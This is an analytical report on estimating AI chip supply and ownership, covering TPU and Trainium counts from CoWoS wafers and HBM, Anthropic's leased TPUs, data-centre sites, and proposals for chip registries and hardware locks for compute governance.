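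Subtracting the shares of Nvidia, AMD and Google from the 87% leaves about 48,000 CoWoS wafers for Amazon in 2025. Allowing for the eight-week lag, Epoch AI's quarterly numbers imply that TSMC packaged about 1.2 million Trainium2 chips that year, or 25 per wafer. The 910,000 extra chips would have needed another 36,000 CoWoS wafers and $1.3 billion of HBM. The four designers' combined share would have risen to about 93% of CoWoS and 94% of HBM. Because both are still below 100%, comparing only total use with total supply would not have revealed the error.

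Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast for Amazon alone was more useful. It was based on TSMC's CoWoS allocations and gave a range of 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) says this forecast "now looks like an underestimate", because its own site counts at Project Rainier suggested a higher number.

With hindsight, the packaging evidence deserved more weight, but it would not have settled the chip count, which depends on how many chips fit on a wafer. Chan and colleagues now assign 65,000 wafers to Amazon for 2025. That gives 1.1 million chips at 17 packages per wafer, their figure for Trainium3, and 1.6 million at 25. Adding the 15,000 wafers they list for Marvell, an Amazon design partner, would raise the second figure to 2.0 million, which matches the mistaken count.

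### Allocations by customer

Morgan Stanley's analysts estimate chip counts by asking Asian suppliers how much CoWoS capacity each customer has booked, then multiplying the wafers by the number of packages on each. Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue for the TPU, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two analysts who read the same accounts.

| Year and family | Epoch AI's CoWoS wafers | Morgan Stanley | Other estimates |
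|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Google | 51,000 | 68,000 (all Broadcom) | JP Morgan 70,000 (all Broadcom) |
| 2025, Google | 81,000 | 85,000 (all Broadcom) | JP Morgan 96,000 (all Broadcom), Global Semi Research 80,000 |
| 2025, Amazon | about 48,000 | 65,000 | – |
| 2026, Google | – | 265,000 (TPUs only) | – |
| 2026, Amazon | – | 100,000 | – |

The 2025 estimates support a TPU count close to Epoch AI's, but for 2024 both banks assign Broadcom about a third more wafers than Epoch AI assigns to the TPU. Broadcom also packages chips for Meta, which is the usual explanation for the gap, but Meta's chips of that period probably didn't use CoWoS. Broadcom may instead have packaged other products or built up stock. If it did neither, Epoch AI's TPU count for 2024 could be too low by as much as a quarter.

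Amazon's difference is also about a third, and estimates of its memory share differ by a similar proportion. Epoch AI gives Amazon 6% of HBM in 2025, and the research firm TrendForce gives it 8%. Amazon's own statement limits the number of Trainium2 chips, so the extra components may have gone into early Trainium3s. The 17,000 extra wafers would be enough for about 290,000 Trainium3s, and the two extra percentage points of HBM would be enough for about 310,000. This fits chief executive Andy Jassy's account that Trainium3 shipments began around the start of 2026, since suppliers would have packaged those chips in late 2025. But the HBM figure is very rough because of rounding, and some of the parts may have been in stock.

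Chan and colleagues list the 2026 wafers by chip. Their figures are forecasts from May, so they get grade D in the inventory.

| Chip | CoWoS wafers | Packages per wafer | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 145,000 | 16 | 2.32 million |
| TPU 8i | 80,000 | 12 | 960,000 |
| TPU 8t | 40,000 | 20 | 800,000 |
| Trainium3 | 100,000 | 17 | 1.7 million |
| Maia 200 | 4,000 | 29 | 116,000 |
| Maia 300 | 5,000 | 11 | 55,000 |

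The list assigned the 8i to Broadcom and the 8t to MediaTek four months before Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described the same split. The counts for Broadcom's two chips total 3.28 million, well above the 1.7 million TPUs in Epoch AI's estimates for the first three quarters. Much of the gap is due to timing, since with an eight-week lag, chips packaged in 2026 ship between about March 2026 and February 2027. Broadcom could match the forecast by shipping 1.1 million TPUs in each of the two quarters after September.

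Packaging capacity is a stronger reason to doubt the TPU total. TPUs use CoWoS-S, and Chan and colleagues put TSMC's CoWoS-S capacity at 20,000 wafers a month at the end of both 2025 and 2026, or 240,000 a year. Yet they allocate 315,000 CoWoS-S wafers at TSMC to customers in 2026, and the TPUs in their forecast alone need 265,000. TSMC may be converting other lines, or the capacity figures may be out of date, since the analysts had only just moved TPU orders from other packagers to TSMC. If 240,000 is the true limit and every customer's allocation is cut by the same proportion, the forecast falls from 4.08 million TPUs to 3.1 million.

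The 8t figure also looks high because the chip, with two 800-square-millimetre dies and six memory stacks, needs almost as much area as Ironwood. At 16 packages per wafer instead of 20, the 40,000 wafers would give 640,000 chips.

In their text, the analysts describe 100,000 wafers for Amazon in 2026, with 70,000 at TSMC and 30,000 at the packaging company ASE. The two Amazon rows in their customer table add up to only 88,000. The other 12,000 appear to be in Marvell's row, because adding them gives exactly the split described in the text. Counting only the Amazon rows would miss 12% of Trainium3 output.

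The 1.7 million Trainium3s would be 76% of the 2.25 million accelerators a year that Amazon's installation rate implies. That leaves room for 550,000 Nvidia GPUs, but AWS plans to add about a million a year. Some of the Trainium3s will not arrive until 2027, and the forecast may be too high. The analysts also say that Trainium2 production ended in 2025. If so, most of the chips Amazon added after February 2026 were Trainium3s, and its estimated stock of 2.3 million Trainium chips is equivalent to nearly 2.1 million H100s, the top of the range.

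The Maia forecast provides a first, weak estimate for a chip family that the inventory had to leave blank. Chan and colleagues assume Maia 200 has one die and 64 gigabytes of memory, a third of Ironwood's, although its 8-bit peak is slightly higher. They may have used the specifications of an earlier design. If the package is as large as Ironwood's, 4,000 wafers would hold 64,000 chips instead of 116,000. Either number of chips would provide 1–2% of the world total of 15 million H100 equivalents, so the allocation supports treating Maia as a minor family for now.

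### How independent the estimates are

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 81,000 wafers from its TPU count, so the figure cannot confirm that count. The figure is useful only as a consistency check, which can show that a count is impossible but not that it is correct. Evidence for the count has to come from wafer data obtained independently of it.

Morgan Stanley's and JP Morgan's allocations meet that condition better than most public evidence, but not completely. You et al. used reports of how TSMC divides its packaging capacity to estimate what a TPU costs, then used that cost to convert revenue into a number of chips. An error in the reports could therefore affect both sides of the comparison. Epoch AI also compares its market shares with those from SemiWiki, an industry website that put AMD at 8% of CoWoS and Google at 13%. But Epoch AI uses SemiWiki as a source for its estimate of total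 CoWoS capacity, so the two sets of shares may agree partly because both are calculated from similar totals.

Figures in an analyst's table often depend on one another. Chan and colleagues calculate the number of chips from CoWoS wafers, then use that number to calculate logic wafers and memory. The three figures therefore agree by construction, and an error in the CoWoS allocation affects all of them.

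Articles also repeat forecasts after the forecasters have revised them. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (July 2025) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026. Tom's Hardware's survey of May 2026 gives the same figure for Nvidia and 150,000 for Broadcom. By then Morgan Stanley had raised its forecasts to 875,000 for Nvidia and 290,000 for Broadcom. The two articles almost certainly repeat one estimate, and a reader who took the second as confirmation of the first would be relying on an outdated forecast.

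An undated post on Webull, an investment platform, gives an even lower forecast of 110,000 wafers for Broadcom and attributes an increase in that forecast to Meta's chips. Morgan Stanley's forecast of total CoWoS demand in 2026 rose by 48% in under ten months, from 1 million wafers to 1.479 million, so an allocation without a date is of little use.

Several firms can also revise their forecasts together because they talk to the same suppliers. In December 2025, *AI ASIC Outlook* (Wu, 2025) raised the research firm Counterpoint's forecast for TPU packaging in 2026, and Morgan Stanley's figures moved in the same direction. Both firms may have observed the same real increase in orders. They may also have heard about it from the same people, and customers can take less than they order. Analysts rarely name their contacts, so an estimator should count two such forecasts as somewhere between one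 and two independent sources.

The best available evidence of independence is a forecast published before the answer was known. Morgan Stanley's early estimate for Trainium2 was such a forecast, but its 2025 wafer figures were published in May 2026, so the analysts could have adjusted them after Amazon's announcement in February.

### Stockpiles, other packagers and changing yields

One year's supply doesn't match the same year's sales because chips and parts are held in storage. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, their memory was worth about $1.5 billion, or 4% of the year's HBM supply. If these chips were left out, that memory would seem to have gone to unknown buyers. Epoch AI includes them and estimates the rest of Nvidia's inventory from the company's balance sheet.

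It makes no such estimate for Google and Amazon, because their design partners hold the unfinished chips. Its figures for both companies are therefore probably too low, especially for memory, which buyers order early when it is scarce. Broadcom's growing inventory figures could help fill this gap if Broadcom reported TPU parts separately.

Annual supply is also an unreliable limit on how many chips a company can make if it has a large stock of parts. Samsung reportedly sent 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use four stacks each. If Huawei uses some of those stacks in 2026, the resulting chips will not draw on that year's HBM supply. Adding up supply over several years reduces the problem, provided the period begins before the stockpiling.

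Companies other than TSMC now do a substantial part of the packaging. Chan and colleagues put their combined capacity at 23,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, compared with TSMC's 70,000, and expect it to reach 50,000 at the end of 2026. By the May allocations, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Amazon send about 275,000 wafers to these companies in 2026, or 19% of total demand. Epoch AI's supply figure covers TSMC alone. Comparing worldwide demand with it would make a correct count look impossible:

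TSMC in 2026, with Epoch AI's midpoints: (70,000 + 100,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 1.02 million wafers

All packagers, with Morgan Stanley's figures: (93,000 + 170,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 1.58 million wafers

The forecast demand of 1.48 million wafers is 45% more than the first total and 6% less than the second. Some companies are also adopting packaging other than CoWoS, such as Intel's EMIB. A chip with that packaging would use no CoWoS wafer, but it would still appear in the HBM figures if it carried HBM.

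Yields change as factories gain experience. If TSMC raises a die yield from 60% to 75%, the same logic wafers provide 25% more chips, and an estimator who keeps the old yield will think there were too few wafers to make the chips counted. Packaging yields matter little for chips on the mature CoWoS-S process, where the difference between 95% and 99% changes the result by 4%. They matter much more for newer processes. When Nvidia's Blackwell chips moved to CoWoS-L, yields started lower, and a chip design change resolved the main problem by late 2024. An improvement from 65% to 95%, the range assumed earlier for the B200, would give 46% more working chips from the same CoWoS wafers.

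## Finding who owns the chips and where they are

Supplies of wafers, packaging and memory limit how many TPUs can be made, but they don't show who has the finished chips. This hardly mattered until the end of 2025, because Google kept the TPUs and Amazon kept the Trainiums. In 2026, Broadcom began supplying TPUs for Anthropic's own use, so an inventory now has to divide the chips among several companies.

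Five companies can have a role in the same chip. One designs it, another legally owns it, a third operates it (installs it and keeps it running), a fourth is the user, which runs AI models on it, and a fifth owns the site and provides the building and power. Google usually has all five roles when it uses a TPU in one of its own data centres to rank search results. For the TPUs that Anthropic leases, the roles belong to different companies.

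### Google's share of the world total

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) announces estimates of which companies own the world's AI chips. Epoch AI assigns every TPU through 2025 to Google and every Trainium and Inferentia chip to Amazon. It uses "ownership" informally. It counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's, and it credits technology companies with all the chips in some data centres that they own jointly with investors.

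Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives the latest world total. It estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's earlier figure of more than 15 million probably covered sales only through September 2025. The total would reach about 60 million by the end of 2026 if it triples again, as it did in 2025.

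Google owned about a quarter of the 20 million. Morris reports in *Google controls ~25% of global AI compute* that Epoch AI's estimate consists of about 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs, so TPUs make up about three-quarters of Google's total. These figures are almost certainly H100 equivalents, not chips, because Epoch AI had already counted 5.7 million TPUs, equal to 3.1 million H100s, by early November 2025. Reading the 3.8 million as a chip count would leave out at least 1.9 million TPUs.

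The GPU part of the estimate depends on Google's share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue but doesn't give each company's share. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to put Google's share at about 9% for 2025. It considers 5% or less very unlikely and 15% unlikely. Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, so a 5% share would give Google 0.65 million of them and 22% of the world total, while a 15% share would give it 1.95 million and 29%. These percentages of the world total don't allow for any error in the TPU count.

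Companies also use chips that others own. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used 1.58 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 million to 2.5 million. Anthropic used 1.19 million but owned very few. Adding Anthropic's figure to the totals for Google and Amazon, its main suppliers, would count most of the chips it uses twice.

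### Anthropic's access to a million TPUs

Google Cloud (2025) announced in October that Anthropic would have "access to up to one million TPU chips", with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* described this as "buying" the chips. But access can mean buying or renting, and Google Cloud didn't say in the announcement how many chips Anthropic would buy and how many it would rent.

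The usual split comes from Patel and colleagues, who estimated in November 2025 that Broadcom would sell Anthropic 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks and Google would rent it the other 600,000. The Next Web later gave the same numbers, probably from the same estimate. Neither Google's announcement nor Anthropic's IPO prospectus confirms them. The prospectus lists the types of chip Anthropic uses but gives no quantities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The split therefore gets grade C in the inventory.

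Later documents contradict part of it. The prospectus describes the Broadcom deal as a set of five-year equipment leases, so Anthropic uses these chips without owning them. Its spending confirms this. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Even if all of that had gone to TPUs at $12,000 each, it would have bought only about 40,000.

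In its account of the Apollo-led financing of $34.5 billion in debt, Epoch AI names a dedicated equipment company, AI XPV. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a special-purpose company that buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. These are almost certainly the same company, which would make AI XPV the legal owner of the TPUs. Since Broadcom sells only chips, another company must supply the racks.

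The 400,000 figure is probably too low as well. Epoch AI estimates that each Ironwood needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the other computer equipment, so the gigawatt that Broadcom planned for Anthropic in 2026 would run roughly 600,000 chips. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and other building loads, each chip needs about 1,920 watts, and the number falls to 520,000. Dividing the gigawatt among only 400,000 chips would give each one 2,500 watts, more than two and a half times the chip's own maximum draw of 960 watts.

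The order values also support this, since Anthropic's orders with Broadcom grew from $10 billion to $21 billion. A reasonable range for the leased chips is therefore 400,000 to 600,000, with the upper half more likely. If the total is still one million, Google rents Anthropic the remaining 400,000 to 600,000.

Google's accounts don't narrow the range. Patel and colleagues estimated the rental contract at $42 billion, which would be most of a $49 billion increase in Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts. If the contract runs for five years, the price per chip would be $1.60 an hour for 600,000 chips or $2.40 an hour for 400,000, and both are believable for a large customer.

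### One chip, one owner

An ownership ledger has a separate column for each role. The table shows both parts of Anthropic's TPU agreement, with Amazon's Trainium2 for comparison.

| Field | Leased TPUs | TPUs rented from Google | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400,000 to 600,000 | 400,000 to 600,000 | 1.4 to 1.5 million |
| Stage | Contracted, deliveries during 2026 | Contracted | Landed by February 2026 |
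| Designer | Google | Google | Amazon |
| Legal owner | AI XPV | Google | Amazon |
| Operator | Fluidstack | Google | Amazon |
| User | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic for more than half, Amazon and other customers |
| Site | Data centres of TeraWulf, Cipher and possibly others | Google data centres, not named | New Carlisle, probably Madison, and others |
| Source grade | C | C | A for the number, B for the users |

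Fluidstack is a small cloud company that installs, cables and tests the leased TPUs. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining are bitcoin miners that also provide data centres.

Amazon owns all the Trainium2 chips in the inventory, but they have several users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Anthropic's share at about 58%, lower than the 75% used earlier to estimate the total from Project Rainier. The 58% is based on the assumption that Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The 1.4 gigawatts come from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, so the 58% isn't necessarily more accurate than the 75%.

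Companies' claims can overlap. Suppose Broadcom delivers 3 million TPUs in a year. AI XPV buys 600,000 of them for Anthropic, and Google buys the other 2.4 million and rents 400,000 of those to Anthropic. The figures in the table are in millions.

| How the estimator counts | Google | AI XPV | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All TPUs as Google's, plus Anthropic's access | 3.0 | – | 1.0 | 4.0 |
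| Google's own chips, plus Anthropic's access | 2.4 | – | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| By legal owner | 2.4 | 0.6 | – | 3.0 |
| By user (Google includes its other customers) | 2.0 | – | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Only the last two methods give the correct total. The first counts all of Anthropic's chips twice, and the second counts the 400,000 rented ones twice. If the estimator also added the chips that Fluidstack operates and those in its landlords' buildings, each leased TPU would appear up to four times.

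Other inventories have rules to prevent counting the same chips twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists GPUs by "owner/operator" and doesn't count tenants separately. That works when one company both owns and operates the chips, but the leased TPUs are owned by one company and operated by another. Epoch AI's estimates of use exclude the chips that Google rents to Anthropic from DeepMind's total.

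The split between Google and AI XPV is uncertain for early 2026, even by legal owner. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic received few or no TPUs from Broadcom in 2025, because in December Broadcom's executives mentioned only orders. It treats 250 megawatts, or about 147,000 Ironwoods, as a loose upper limit on deliveries to Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. It estimates that Broadcom shipped 441,000 TPUs in total that quarter. Google therefore received between 294,000 and 441,000, and assigning all 441,000 to Google could overstate its purchases by half.

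Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of TPU production for 2026 as a whole. By the definitions above, those chips belong to AI XPV, but the percentage is still a useful estimate of how much of the year's output did not go to Google.

### More holders, hosts and orders

Anthropic's later orders are much larger. Broadcom disclosed in April 2026 that it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, on top of the first gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts". ServerNews' *Broadcom одолжит Anthropic до $42 млрд, чтобы та получила чипы Broadcom* lists another 5 gigawatts that Google Cloud is to provide over five years.

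The prospectus gives $161.2 billion in rent for the Broadcom leases, while CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports a lease commitment of $125.2 billion. The larger value probably covers both orders and the smaller one only the second, so adding them would count the second order twice. The $36 billion difference is close to the debt raised for the first gigawatt, and dividing $125.2 billion by 3.5 gigawatts also gives almost $36 billion per gigawatt.

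Some of the chips will come from companies that Anthropic hasn't named. Tom's Hardware reports that the prospectus includes an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity from Google and other TPU providers, with delivery between 2028 and 2031. The other providers may own the TPUs or lease them from someone else, so anyone compiling an inventory can't yet assign these chips to an owner.

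Patel and colleagues also expected deals with Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), another AI developer. Some of these could be rentals, in which case Google would still own the chips. Meta, for example, has signed a cloud agreement with Google. The inventory should list a customer as an owner only when there is evidence that it has bought chips.

TPUs have fewer possible hosts than possible customers. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia has invested in many of the small cloud companies that specialise in AI, which gives those companies a reason to avoid competing chips. As a result, Fluidstack and the bitcoin miners do most of the outside hosting of TPUs.

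Google supports these arrangements by promising to pay Fluidstack's data-centre rent if Fluidstack can't. Google's name can therefore appear in the documents for a building where it owns no chips. An estimator who took the guarantee as a sign of ownership would count Anthropic's leased TPUs as Google's.

Amazon's ownership of Trainium is simpler for now. Chief executive Andy Jassy said in October 2026 that customers kept asking to use Trainium outside AWS, according to the transcript published by 鲍, but outside sales are not due until the end of 2027. If Amazon keeps to that schedule, it will be accurate to assign every Trainium to Amazon for almost all of 2027. The first outside deliveries may also be small, because AWS customers already take new capacity almost as soon as Amazon installs it.

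### Whether outside sales make counting easier

When Google buys a TPU for itself, only Google and its suppliers have records of the purchase. A sale to an outside customer also leaves records with the buyer, its lenders and the company hosting the chips. Some of these companies have to publish accounts, and the leases became public because Anthropic filed a prospectus.

These filings give dollar amounts far more often than chip counts. At $36 billion per gigawatt and 600,000 chips per gigawatt, the rent comes to about $60,000 per chip. At that rate, $161.2 billion would cover about 2.7 million Ironwoods. This estimate is rough because later deliveries will include newer chips with a different price and power draw.

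The records on the two sides of a deal often don't match. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships. Anthropic and its partner named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. The prospectus describes Google's cloud contract, but that contract isn't among the four, which implies that Google's filings don't name Anthropic. The prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it.

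Contract values can also change between versions of the same document. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* cites a confidential draft of the prospectus that put Anthropic's minimum spending with Google at $111.1 billion. The public version gives $114.5 billion. An estimator needs to record which version each number came from, or the two could look like separate contracts.

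Outside sales therefore make individual deals easier to find, but they also make it harder to work out who owns the chips. They affect the TPU total less, because an estimator can still get it from Broadcom's deliveries to all buyers and then divide it among the owners. If the owners' shares add up to more than the total, at least one share is too high.

This method will be harder to use for Trainium, because Amazon's statements have so far covered only the chips it keeps. Once Amazon begins selling chips, it would also have to report those, or estimators would need to find each buyer.

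### Dividing a company's chips among its sites

Epoch AI's data on chip ownership doesn't include estimates of which countries the chips are in. Its separate data on large AI data centres gives locations but covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. American hyperscalers build data centres in many countries, so the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of where its chips run.

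An estimator can use several public sources to find the sites, but none of them shows how many chips of each type are inside.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Location, floor area, backup generators | Chip type, and sometimes the real tenant |
| Power contracts | Upper limit on the site's power | How much of the power the site already uses |
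| Satellite images | Finished buildings and cooling equipment | Chip type and empty racks |
| Cloud-region lists | Chip types that customers can rent in an area | Quantities, exact buildings, chips for internal use |
| Landlords' filings | Tenant, megawatts, planned dates | Number of chips |

Power contracts can also last much longer than the hardware. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Such a contract could power four successive sets of chips, so it can't show which generation a site has at a given time.

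Estimating the number of chips from the power available to the computers requires knowing the type of chip. The table uses Epoch AI's power estimates for chips and their supporting computer equipment.

| Chip | Watts per chip | Chips in 100 megawatts | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 1,700 | 59,000 | 137,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
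| Trainium2 | 871 | 115,000 | 75,000 |

A site's computing power is easier to estimate than its number of TPUs. Ironwood and Nvidia's GB200, which date from roughly the same period, differ by only 13% in computing power per megawatt, while the older H100 provides about half as much per megawatt as Ironwood. A building's opening date can therefore be more useful for the estimate than the chips' maker.

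Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has at each campus, so this example is invented. Suppose satellite images and permits suggest that a new Google campus has 300 megawatts for its computers. If all the chips are Ironwood TPUs, the campus holds about 176,000 of them, equivalent to 411,000 H100s. If they are all Nvidia GB200s, it holds no TPUs but has the equivalent of 363,000 H100s.

The inventory should list this campus as having between zero and 176,000 TPUs unless there is direct evidence of its mix of TPUs and GPUs. TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's computing power, and assuming that they use the same share of this campus's electricity would give 132,000 Ironwoods. But the mix may differ between campuses, because Google may put most of its GPUs in a few places where cloud customers want them and almost none elsewhere. A cloud-region list could raise the minimum above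 zero if Google rents out TPUs from this campus, but it wouldn't show how many are there.

Anthropic's leased TPUs should be easier to locate than Google's own. Augment lists reported sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. If a host builds a data centre only for these chips, the estimator has no GPUs to subtract and can count about 59,000 Ironwoods for every 100 megawatts of power supplied to the computers. The estimator still has to check whether the host's published megawatts include cooling and whether the chips have arrived.

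The estimates for individual sites also have to agree with the company total. The chips Google owned at the end of 2025 would need about 5.1 gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's figures of about 1,009 H100 equivalents per megawatt for the TPU fleet and 945 for Nvidia's GPUs. If an estimator had found Google sites whose computers used 3 gigawatts, about 40% of the power needed would still be unaccounted for. Some of the missing chips would be at unidentified sites, and others might not be installed yet. The ledger should list them in a row marked "site unknown", because spreading them over the known campuses would make the estimate for each campus too high.

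## Replacing estimates with compulsory records

An outside estimator who can't locate some chips has to list them as "site unknown". A government could order the owner to say where they are. Whether it needs to do so depends on how it will use the count.

### How much precision each use needs

Large errors in the estimates have little effect on a trend line. If every estimate is 20% too low, the growth rate is still correct. If only the latest estimate is 20% too low and the world's stock doubles every seven months, that estimate is about two months behind.

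Export decisions need more precision, but not always much more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. If each chip equals about one H100, as Nvidia's H200 does in peak 8-bit performance, the approved chips amount to 4.4% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world total were a fifth higher or lower, that share would be 3.7% or 5.5%, which would hardly alter the decision.

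Epoch AI notes that H200 exporters must show that sales to China won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, a licence condition that is harder to judge. At $15 per gigabyte, 880,000 H200s need about $1.9 billion of HBM. The four designers that Epoch AI tracks left an estimated $3.5 billion of HBM for other buyers in 2025. That estimate depends too heavily on the assumed memory price to settle the question, but the memory makers' delivery records could settle it.

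A compulsory limit on every large holder's computing requires far more precise counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the strictest published proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI. The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow no more than 16 H100 equivalents, or six of Google's Ironwood TPUs, in one place outside monitored facilities. Running at 40% of their 8-bit peak, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

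To enforce such a limit, the regulator needs a count for each holder. A world total doesn't help, even if it is accurate to 1%, because 1% of 20 million H100 equivalents is 200,000, and a single company could hold them all.

### Buterin's pause button

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, prefers to make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a crucial moment, according to the passage Windows Central quotes. The cut would apply to all holders of computing power at once and give people time to prepare for dangerous AI systems.

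He mentions registering hardware and verifying its location as ways to do this, then suggests a more advanced one. Manufacturers would fit a trusted chip to industrial-scale AI hardware, but not to consumer hardware. The chip would let the hardware run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies couldn't shut down a company's hardware while letting an army's keep running.

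The lock would stop a TPU that Google keeps just as it would stop a GPU that Nvidia sells, and nobody would have to count the locked chips to stop them. Only chips made before the rule would need counting, because they have no lock.

Suppose 60 million H100 equivalents were already installed when the rule began, and the total kept doubling every seven months. The old chips would fall to 10% of the total after about 23 months and to 1% after about 47. Until then, the lock alone could not achieve the cut Buterin wants, and governments would have to find the old chips and switch them off by other means.

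Buterin calls the measure a stopgap because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. But he still supported the idea in December 2025, when, according to Asianet Newsable, he responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt construction of large AI data centres by arguing for a pause button instead.

### Registry designs and chips that are never sold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a basic registry in which each advanced AI chip gets a unique identifier during production, and producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. The registry would partly cover in-house chips, because Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rely on outside foundries, so each of their chips changes hands at least once. It would show how many TPUs Broadcom delivered to Google, but not whether Google later moved them to another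 country, rented them to Anthropic or scrapped them, because the owner would stay the same.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tracking chips from fabrication to data centre to destruction. This would be the first phase of a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would restrict other countries' access to the most advanced chips. But the reports would come from producers, sellers and resellers, who aren't involved when Google scraps a TPU. The scheme would also need reports from owners to track in-house chips until they are destroyed.

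*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners or data-centre operators tell a central regulator from the start which chips they have and where. A sale would only require updating the entry. This is the best design for in-house chips, and the paper rates it as highly feasible in less than a year. The paper also proposes a register of data centres, including some that have no AI chips but could be converted later. One possible threshold is 1 megawatt, which the paper equates with about 1,000 H100s. A megawatt would run about 590 Ironwoods at 1,700 watts each, or 1,370 H100 equivalents.

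*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering chips at the factory and recording transfers across organisations or borders. Google would therefore have to report moving its own TPUs from Iowa to Finland. Independent auditors would inspect large facilities, because without these checks the system could become "symbolic rather than operational".

Scher and colleagues would locate chips by combining mandatory reporting and supply-chain tracking with intelligence work, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. The duty to keep a chip in a monitored facility would apply regardless of who owns it or whether it was ever sold.

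Other designs put the tracking in the hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists altering the chip and faking its location as two ways to cheat. In-house chips add another problem, because Google would design the circuit used to monitor it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an alternative, FlexHEG, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. If an independent company made that processor, inspectors would not have to trust Google's design.

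### Who could be made to report

The companies along the supply chain already keep most of the necessary records. The table shows what a regulator could learn from each.

| Who reports | Record | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Wafers, working dies and finished packages of each design | How many packages TSMC completed | Packages completed elsewhere, later owners and locations |
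| HBM makers | Stacks delivered to each customer | An upper limit on chips that use HBM, once stockpiles are included | Chips without HBM, and which chip each stack went into |
| Design partners | Deliveries and invoices by chip and customer | Who first received each chip | Chips from other suppliers, later moves |
| Assemblers | Test logs and rack build sheets | Which modules work and which rack they went into | Chips that went to another assembler, whether the rack is running |
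| Hyperscalers | Asset register with serial number, site and status | Which chips the company admits to holding, and where | Anything the company leaves out |

A regulator that could demand only two kinds of record should choose records of finished packages, which capture each chip when it comes into existence, and asset registers, which list it for the rest of its life. It would need package records from every packager, because TSMC no longer does all the packaging. Design partners' records are the next priority. They would show Google's and Anthropic's shares of Broadcom's sales, which now have to be guessed, but would reveal less about Amazon, which does more of the design partner's work itself.

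HBM delivery records are a useful check because they come from different companies, mostly outside Taiwan. If TSMC and Google both left out the same 50,000 chips, their records would still match, but the memory makers' records would show about 400,000 more stacks than the reported chips account for. This check doesn't work for chips without HBM.

### What the law already requires

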